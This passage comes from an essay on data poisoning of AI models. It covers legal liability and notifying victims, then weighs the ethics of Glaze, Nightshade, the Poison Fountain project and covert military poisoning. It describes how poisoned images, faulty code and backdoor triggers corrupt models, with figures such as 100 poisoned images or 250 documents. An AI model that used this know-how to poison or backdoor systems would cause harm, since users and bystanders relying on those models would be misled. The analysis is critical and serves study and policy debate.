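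The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The longer limit suits a drug that causes illness decades later, but not a dormant backdoor. If an 11-year-old car hits a cyclist because its backdoor is triggered for the first time, the injury is immediate, so the ten-year limit applies and the claim is too late unless a substantial modification has restarted the ten-year period.

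The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or a lost loan, so it would not help a baker whose loan application a poisoned model rejected. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over bringing such rules back. For now, the baker has to rely on discrimination law and national rules on negligence.

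### Is it a crime to publish misleading pages?

The attacker who used a stolen login almost certainly committed a crime in most countries. The law is much less clear about someone who posts false pages on his own website and waits for AI companies to collect them.

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one part of which forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues found in 2020 that courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service was enough to violate this part. They expected the Supreme Court to choose the narrower reading, and it did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). On that reading, someone who poisons a system through its normal inputs does not violate this part of the law, because they don't bypass a technical barrier.

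Another part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) fits poisoning better. Open Casebook's *CFAA and Web Scraping* reprints the provision, which covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that poisoning very likely meets this test, but they were considering a user who feeds bad inputs directly into a system that learns from them, as Tay's users did.

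A person who only publishes pages has several defences. The company's crawler requested the page, so it is doubtful that he sent anything without authorisation. Prosecutors would also have to prove that he meant to damage a model, not just to mislead or amuse human readers, and that the model was damaged. One false article among billions of pages may have no measurable effect. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) ask when harmless inputs become malicious and at what point a learning system counts as damaged.

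Courts have been reluctant to treat false information as hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to give false details to job websites to test them for discrimination. A federal court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

European law has a similar gap. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires countries to punish people who, without the right to do so, seriously disrupt a system or alter the data on it, but someone who edits his own website alters only his own data.

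Legislators have good reason not to close this gap with a broad new crime. A law against publishing falsehoods that might mislead a machine could catch novelists, satirists and people who are simply wrong, as well as protesters, whether or not their protest is justified. A narrower law could require proof that the person intended a model to cause serious harm. Existing laws may already cover the worst cases. For example, someone who plants false pages so that a chatbot will steer savers to a fake investment may be guilty of fraud.

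### The United States and China

American patients mostly depend on state law about negligence and defective products. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that courts had generally not held software companies liable under product law when hackers attacked their products. Courts also had no accepted standard of careful AI development to judge a company by.

That is beginning to change. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app to go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. The case concerned a teenager's suicide, not poisoning. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration listed data poisoning among the threats that makers of AI medical devices should address. This was nonbinding draft guidance, but a patient's lawyer could use it to show that the danger was well known.

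China regulates the training data of some AI systems directly. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public require providers to use lawful sources and take effective measures to improve the accuracy and objectivity of their data. Under a 2024 technical document, providers should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. This limit may keep out a site full of banned material, but not 250 ordinary-looking poisoned documents on a large, respectable site.

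A patient in China whose tumour was missed might have an easier claim than one in the United States. Under Article 1223 of China's Civil Code, a patient injured by a defective medical device can claim from either its maker or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from whoever is responsible. A court would first have to accept that poisoned diagnostic software is a defective device. Users of an ordinary chatbot are in a weaker position, because in a case about a chatbot's false answer, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove the company was at fault.

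China's criminal law punishes people who delete, alter or add data in a computer system if the consequences are serious. Like the European rules, this law fits an intruder better than someone who changes only their own website.

### What victims are owed after discovery

If the developer learns of the poisoning after a year, it should immediately tell every hospital that uses the system, because only the hospitals know who the patients are. The hospitals should stop relying on the system for women over 60 and review the scans it cleared. The university team should withdraw the bad scans and publish a warning, since other companies may have trained models on them.

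As with the refused loan applicants, none of this should wait until someone identifies the attacker.

Deciding whether to tell patients before or after the review is harder. The targeted group has 10,000 scans a year, and writing to everyone at once would frighten thousands of healthy women. If each scan takes three minutes, re-reading them would take 500 hours, which five radiologists could finish in under three weeks. The hospital could then reasonably review the scans first, contact the women whose results had changed, and then tell everyone else. If the review would take a year, the hospital should tell all the women at the start so that anyone with symptoms could ask for another scan.

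The law requires only some of this. Once the relevant part of the AI Act applies, a developer with reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must fix, disable or recall it and inform the organisations using it. That provision does not require anyone to notify patients. EU data protection law requires organisations to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk, and altering personal records can be a breach. But this duty covers the people whose records the attacker altered, who may not be the people the model later misjudged. China's rules require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities.

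Compensation raises a problem of proof. A clean system would have missed 10 of the group's 100 cancers, and the poisoned one missed 50, so for each of those 50 women the chance that the poisoning caused the error is 40 in 50, or 80%. If a court asks only whether the poisoning more likely than not caused the error, all 50 meet that standard, including the ten whose tumours a clean system would also have missed.

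The same rule can be harsh in other cases. If a clean system would have missed 30 of the 50 cancers, the poisoning caused the other 20 errors, so there is a 40% chance that it caused any one woman's missed diagnosis. None of the women would pass the test, although the attack certainly harmed 20 of them. A fairer rule would compensate each woman for 40% of her loss. Running a clean version of the system on the saved scans could be better still, because it could show which tumours that version would have found. Each woman would still have to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

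### Finding the victims and repairing the model

The hospital can manage its review because it knows which group the attacker targeted. If it knew only that the system was poisoned, it would have to re-read all 100,000 scans, which would take one radiologist 5,000 hours, or about three working years. It could instead run a separately trained system on all the scans and re-read only those on which the two systems disagreed, but it could then miss tumours that both had overlooked.

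The records needed to establish responsibility may no longer exist. The AI Act will require developers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but Abtahi and colleagues expect hospitals to take longer than that to notice many attacks. Hospitals usually keep scans for years, but without the logs they may not know which version of the system analyzed them. US rules generally require lenders to keep consumer loan applications for only 25 months. A chatbot company may not know the names of the people who received a false answer.

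The origin of the poison can be just as hard to trace. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies running commercial crawlers, including AI companies, do not publish what they fetch or store. In their 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues urged developers to design systems so that attacks could be investigated later, with suitable logs, alerts and a plan for responding. A developer that kept no such records would be partly responsible for any victims it could not find.

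Repairing the model is also difficult, because the developer must know which samples to remove before retraining it. If the university recorded who contributed each scan, the developer could remove every scan that came through the stolen login. Otherwise it might have to discard all 400,000 scans, which could make the new system less accurate for other patients.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several methods for making a model "unlearn" data without full retraining. None reliably removed the effects of the poison, even when the researchers specified exactly which samples to forget.

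A more dependable method must be set up before training. Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove a sample's influence, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. If the 900 poisoned scans were scattered at random across 20 parts, each part would contain about 45 of them, and the developer would have to retrain every model. If the developer had kept each contributor's scans together, it would need to retrain only one of the 20. But each model learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy.

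Even a perfect repair fixes only the copies the developer controls. Other hospitals may have fine-tuned the old system, and other companies may still have the original 400,000 scans. A recall notice helps only if someone kept a list of who has the system or the scans.

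## Whether poisoning can be justified as self-defence, protest or war

Some people who poison training data openly defend it. Many are artists who don't want AI models to learn from their work. Others want to damage chatbots because they think AI is dangerous. A US Army lawyer has also argued that the United States should poison its enemies' military systems. A good enough reason can outweigh most objections to poisoning, so it matters whether any of these reasons is good enough.

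Under the ethics of self-defence, a person may use force against an attacker only if nothing milder would work and the force is proportionate to the threat. Force that also hurts bystanders is much harder to justify, because they have done nothing wrong. For example, a woman may knock down a man who is snatching her bag, but she may not drive her car into a queue of people because he is standing in it.

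### What Glaze and Nightshade do

Glaze and Nightshade, two programs from the University of Chicago, change pictures in small ways that people hardly notice but that distort what a model learns from them.

Glaze protects an artist's style from imitation by image models. Someone can fine-tune such a model on about 20 of an illustrator's pictures in under 20 minutes, but if she has treated them with Glaze, the imitations come out in a recognisably different style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that, in surveys and tests involving more than 1,000 artists, the tool disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time in normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against countermeasures. When an artist had treated only a quarter of her online work, 87.2% of the artists surveyed still rated the protection a success.

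Nightshade attacks the image model itself, so it affects everyone who uses that model. It alters pictures of dogs, for example, so that a model learns from them as if they showed cats. Shan, Ding and colleagues (*Nightshade*, 2023) tested it by updating Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image model, with 100,000 clean pictures and some poisoned ones. After 100 poisoned pictures of one subject, the model drew something else 85% of the time when asked for that subject. Prompts with closely related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", failed 76% of the time, while prompts with unrelated words were almost unaffected.

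That small number of pictures was enough for the same reason that 300 junk emails could corrupt the made-up spam filter. Only about 0.1% of captions in one large collection mention a dog, so an update of 100,000 pictures would include roughly 100 clean dog pictures.

The researchers then poisoned many subjects at once, using 100 pictures for each. The table shows how well the model's pictures matched the requests and how far their quality fell short of real pictures'.

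| Subjects poisoned | Match with request (higher is better) | Quality gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 0.20 | 49.4 |

To wreck the model in this way, the researchers needed 25,000 poisoned pictures for 250 subjects, which would be a fifth of the update if they used the same 100,000 clean pictures as before. When they trained a smaller model from scratch, an attack needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to its subject. If that share holds for a collection with 600,000 dog pictures, artists would have to get 12,000 altered dog pictures into it.

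### Protection that wears out

Other researchers soon found ways around these tools. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) imitated ten artists using only protected pictures. Crowd workers compared the results with imitations based on unprotected pictures, and the team concluded that anyone could easily bypass Glaze and two similar tools. The crowd workers were not artists, but their opinions are still relevant because most of an artist's customers aren't artists either. Most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits.

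The makers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific methods in that study. However, Hönig and colleagues point out that artists always have to act first. Once someone has downloaded a picture, the illustrator cannot update that copy, and the downloader can wait for a better way to remove its protection.

Nightshade has the same weakness. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds protected pictures and removes the protection. According to the University of Cambridge, the program recognised Nightshade's pictures with 99.98% accuracy. By then people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models can defeat six kinds of protection.

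Unreliable protection can leave an artist worse off than no protection. In the Glaze survey, 53% of artists who posted work online expected to post less of it or take it down because of AI imitation. An artist who keeps posting because she trusts Glaze may expose hundreds of pictures she would otherwise have withheld. Toolmakers should therefore be frank about their tools' limits, as Nightshade's makers were when they warned, according to MediaNama (2024), that AI companies would find ways around it.

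They also said that they aimed to make unlicensed training more expensive, not to break models. Ben Zhao, one of the makers, told the podcast Big Brains that Nightshade gives copyright "a little bit of teeth". But Nightshade can push companies towards paying artists only if avoiding the poison costs more than a licence. Suppose cleaning costs a hundredth of a cent per picture and a licence costs one cent. A company that wants 500 million pictures could then clean them for $50,000 or license them for $5 million.

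A company could also discard the pictures it recognises as poisoned. Shan and colleagues count this as a success, because the artist wanted the company to leave her work alone. On that view, better detection could help artists, as long as companies don't use it to remove the poison and train on the pictures anyway.

### A trap in one's own picture

Artists who use poisoning tools say they are defending their work against people who took it without asking. Some defenders of AI reply that a model learning from a public picture does nothing worse than a student studying it, so there is no attack to defend against.

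An artist can justify using Glaze without winning that argument. She never promised strangers accurate training data. People looking at her picture still see what she drew, and only someone trying to copy her style gets a bad result.

Nightshade is harder to justify because the damage spreads to other users. Owning something does not entitle a person to set whatever trap they like in it. In the English case *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a man set a spring gun to protect his tulips, and it injured a youth who had climbed into the garden to fetch a neighbour's peahen. The court held him liable. He had put up no warning, and protecting tulips did not justify shooting someone.

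In most cases Nightshade does far less damage. A customer who asks for a car and gets a cow loses a few minutes and perhaps a small fee, while the artist may be protecting her living. Even a programme that describes pictures to blind people might cope, since captioning software in the researchers' tests often still named what a poisoned picture really showed. Nightshade also mostly affects companies that ignored a request to stay away, because those that respect such requests never collect the picture. However, it can also affect a university team that innocently uses a collection someone else has gathered. A warning beside the picture would help that team and do the artist little harm, since she wants to put trainers off.

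Nightshade also meets the necessity condition fairly well, because companies can ignore an opt-out list without anyone finding out, and an artist who takes her work offline loses her main way of attracting customers. Whether it works remains in doubt, and this matters because a defence with no chance of stopping a threat cannot justify harming others. Nightshade has little chance of stopping a company that cleans its training data, but a better chance of stopping one that doesn't.

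Defensive poisoning has some official support. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a tool that alters photographs to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or child abuse material. Like Glaze, the tool mainly affects the person misusing the picture, and it protects something more important than an artist's style.

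### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which supplies deliberately faulty text and code, launched in January 2026 and relies on website owners to pass its material to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its organisers as calling machine intelligence a threat to the human species and saying they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Red Hot Cyber, five people are involved, some of whom work for large American AI companies.

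In their November 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues found that the project's code passes a public cleaning procedure almost as often as real code. They also tested the project's text, and between 0.1% and 50.8% of it survived, depending on the procedure. The errors they found by hand include a program with two branches of a condition swapped and a sports report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

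After filtering, 65.2% of the remaining code samples were defective, almost the same share as before. The filters rejected text because of its form, not because it contained anything false.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material or test any company's private filters. Their result for code also depends on the code being in a public repository, where developers would collect it. In the first half of 2026, the Common Crawl archive stored only 14 documents from the project's feed, although AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more.

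Anthropic's announcement that 250 documents can plant a backdoor reportedly encouraged Poison Fountain's organisers. That result probably doesn't apply to their project, because those documents all taught the model the same thing. Poison Fountain's errors differ between documents, so they are more like tired workers' mistakes, which do less damage. If the project works at all, it will probably need far more than 250 documents.

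A failed protest can still be worthwhile if it draws attention to an injustice. But one of Poison Fountain's organisers described it as a weapon, and a weapon must have some chance of success to justify the risk to other people.

### Pressure on companies

One argument for this kind of poisoning is that ordinary people have few other ways to influence technology companies. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) describe the power people have because companies depend on their data. People can withhold or delete their data, which the researchers call a data strike, or give it to a competitor. They can also poison it, for instance by playing pop music in an empty room so that a music service misjudges what people like them enjoy. McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) similarly describe "technologies of resistance" that shift power from the owners of AI models to the people affected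 by them.

Leverage works by giving a company a reason to change what it does. An artist who uses Nightshade wants companies to pay for her work or leave it alone, and a company can do either. Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage the technology itself, so it is hard to see what a company could offer them. A website owner who joins the project may have a better case if he only wants crawlers to stay off his site, because crawlers that stay away collect no more poison from him.

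Vincent and colleagues consider poisoning the most ethically and legally difficult of the three options. They call it "inherently deceptive" and say it can harm other users. Someone who lies on a dating site may protect his privacy, but he also wastes the time of the people it matches him with. Poisoning also often takes technical skill, so the people best placed to use it already have more influence than most. And if a company detects and deletes the poisoned data, the effect is the same as a data strike, which people could have held without deceiving anyone.

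Obfuscation is another possible justification. The privacy scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defined it in 2015 as producing misleading, ambiguous or false data to evade, distract or confuse. TrackMeNot (2006) hides a person's real web searches among invented ones, and AdNauseam (2014) clicks on every advertisement so that advertisers cannot tell what interests the user. In the summary of her 2025 talk *Ethical Obfuscation*, Nissenbaum asks whether generative AI offers new opportunities for the method.

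Obfuscation is easiest to defend when people cannot avoid being watched and give false information only about themselves. This defence applies much better to an artist who disguises her style than to Poison Fountain, whose false statements about programming and baseball don't hide anyone. Vincent and colleagues note that Brunton and Nissenbaum also took seriously obfuscation's dishonesty, waste and effects on other people. For example, a small shop might have to pay for AdNauseam's click even though no customer saw its advertisement.

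### Is it civil disobedience?

Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University argued in April 2026 that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience when AI companies threaten people's privacy, work or safety with the state's approval. Their article, which Stuff republished from The Conversation, compares poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus and with labour sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls.

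The article quotes the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the best-known account of civil disobedience. Rawls defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change a law or policy. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences, and should normally have tried legal means first. An artist who alters her own pictures probably breaks no law, so she doesn't need this defence, but it is unsettled whether Poison Fountain breaks one.

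Poison Fountain is only partly public. The organisers advertise the project and discuss it on Reddit, but they are anonymous, and the poison works only if developers mistake it for ordinary material. Rawls wanted civil disobedience to be public because it appeals to other citizens' sense of justice. A programmer who gets faulty code from a chatbot doesn't know that anyone is protesting, unlike the people on Parks's bus, who could all see her protest.

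Feeding false data to a crawler is not violent in itself, but Rawls also ruled out acts likely to injure people, and whether poisoning injures anyone depends on how people use the model. Similarly, the salt in the sugar bowl spoils the guests' coffee as well as the hotel's reputation. Poisoning may do more lasting harm, for example if a patient receives a wrong dose because of a model's error.

The organisers also avoid any penalty by staying anonymous. This is understandable if they work for AI companies, which would presumably dismiss them. But accepting punishment is one way for protesters to show that they respect the law in general and are not exempting themselves from it.

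Poisoning is not obviously a last resort either, because open protest sometimes works. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that in June 2018, after its employees protested, Google announced it would not renew a military AI contract. The same study describes a less successful protest, over a contract that barred companies from cutting off service because of boycott pressure. Employees' objections had not changed company policy by 2024.

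Website owners can also take the even milder step of blocking crawlers. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had chosen to do this. Some crawlers disguise themselves or ignore requests to stay away. But an owner who can recognise a crawler well enough to send it poison can usually block it instead, so poisoning is rarely necessary to protect the owner's own pages. The organisers could correctly answer that blocking does nothing about the danger from AI, but that is an argument for attacking AI in general rather than for defending a website.

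### Disobedience in secret

Kimberley Brownlee, unlike Rawls, has argued that civil disobedience can be secret at first if the people responsible explain themselves afterwards, because advance notice may let the authorities prevent it. A poisoner could meet this standard by later publishing a list of the poisoned pages. Developers could then remove those pages, but some users would already have relied on a model trained on them.

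Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), which defends some disobedience that is covert, anonymous or otherwise uncivil. People who sheltered fugitives from slavery had to act in secret, and it would be absurd to criticise them for that secrecy. This is a good reason to reject the idea that resistance must always be public.

The comparison with people who sheltered fugitives from slavery helps Poison Fountain less than it first appears to. They deceived slave catchers to protect the fugitives from them. Poison Fountain deceives AI companies, but if it succeeds it also misleads the companies' customers, who can't protect themselves because the poisoning is secret. The defence would be stronger for someone who secretly poisoned a system that a government used only to track down dissidents, because the poisoning would mislead the wrongdoers and protect the people they were pursuing.

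### The people who use the damaged model

Tanner and colleagues concede that people trust AI too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, also warns of collateral damage.

Suppose programmers use a model to write 10 million pieces of code a week, and one in 1,000 contains a serious error that nobody catches. If poisoning makes such errors 1% more common, there will be 100 more of them every week, and one might be in a hospital program that calculates drug doses. The company's error rate would rise from 0.100% to 0.101%, a change it might not notice. The poisoning would therefore put patients at risk without pressuring the company to change.

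Greater damage would put more pressure on the company, but if its model's error rate doubled, the company would probably go back to an earlier version. Until it did, users would suffer twice as many errors. Whether the damage is small or large, most of the harm falls on people other than those whose decisions the poisoners oppose.

The organisers could reply that human extinction would be far worse than some faulty code. If poisoning reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save, on average, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. That would outweigh considerable harm to users.

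This argument is weak because nobody has evidence that poisoning reduces the risk by one in a million rather than increasing it by as much. Poisoning might slow developers down, but it might also make dangerous systems less predictable, or lead companies to keep their training data secret, making their models harder for outsiders to check. Someone could use the same arithmetic to defend almost any sabotage, including sabotage of AI safety research. A very large possible benefit cannot justify harming bystanders unless there is some reason to expect the benefit.

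False stories planted for live search already mislead people, although this is not data poisoning in the strict sense. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a cat in a top hat that spoke Cantonese, according to Google's AI summaries. He accepts that such tricks expose the limits of AI systems but doubts that they count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Unlike a subtle error in a computer program, a ridiculous story about a cat at least shows readers that they shouldn't trust the summary.

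### Corrupting an enemy's weapons

Armies have more freedom to deceive than protesters. The law of war allows ruses such as camouflage and dummy tanks. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the data its adversaries use to train military AI. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti suggests that intelligence agencies could begin in peacetime, by hacking or by recruiting an engineer on the other side.

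The best argument for poisoning in war is that it could replace something worse. If a backdoor stopped enemy drones from firing at a convoy, it would protect the soldiers without killing anyone, whereas bombing the drones' control centre might kill the operators and the people living next door.

A poisoned drone may still fire, though, and if it no longer recognises a tank, it may attack a bus instead. Conti acknowledges this danger and wants planners to design triggers that work only in specific military situations. Yet he also counts enemy "misfires" among the benefits of poisoning. A misfire that sends a missile into an empty field may be a benefit, but he doesn't explain how planners could make sure the missile lands there. Poisoning that stops a weapon from firing is therefore much easier to justify than poisoning that changes what it fires at.

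The choice of disguise matters too. A backdoor that makes an enemy's system identify tanks as rocks is a form of camouflage, but one that makes it identify them as ambulances is closer to painting a red cross on a tank, which the law of war forbids. If the enemy discovered the trick, its soldiers might stop trusting the system when it identified real ambulances.

### When civilians use the same data

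Armies must distinguish between military targets and civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether corrupting data counts as an attack if it destroys nothing, and Conti regards the law-of-war principles as guidance rather than binding rules for covert action outside armed conflict. The moral reason for the distinction applies whatever the operation's legal status, because poisoning a system endangers the civilians who depend on it.

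The distinction is hard to respect when armies and civilians train models on the same data. An enemy army and a flood-rescue charity, for example, could both use the same public collection of aerial photographs. If someone poisoned it so that models overlooked lorries with green covers, the army's drones could miss a supply convoy, but the charity's drones could also miss a family stranded on the roof of a green-covered lorry.

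A rarer trigger, such as a pattern that appears only on one army's vehicles, would reduce this risk but might not remove it. Backdoors can respond to things their makers did not intend, as when the driving system trained to erase a rider in yellow also erased one in blue. A state that cares about civilians should therefore poison only data it knows only the enemy's military will use, even if that is much harder than tampering with a public collection.

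A state would also have selfish reasons not to poison shared data. Conti warns that the United States is itself vulnerable because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. If rival states all poisoned shared collections, each could end up training its weapons on data that another had poisoned, and any hospital or carmaker that used the same collections could end up training its systems on poisoned data too.

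Conti considers an operation necessary if it offers a concrete military advantage. Self-defence demands more, since almost any sabotage of a rival's army would bring some advantage, even in peacetime against a country that never attacks. Conti also sees an opportunity to recruit insiders among the many Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States, but if agencies recruited even a few of them, thousands of others could come under suspicion in both countries.

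A backdoor can also outlast the war. The enemy might sell its old drones to a mountain-rescue service, or a company might build a civilian product from the same model. Landmines cause a similar problem, and international rules require armies to record where they lay them and clear them once the fighting ends. A state that poisons military data could keep a record of what it planted and disclose it after the war. But Conti wants the operation to remain deniable, which would prevent the state from warning the new owners.
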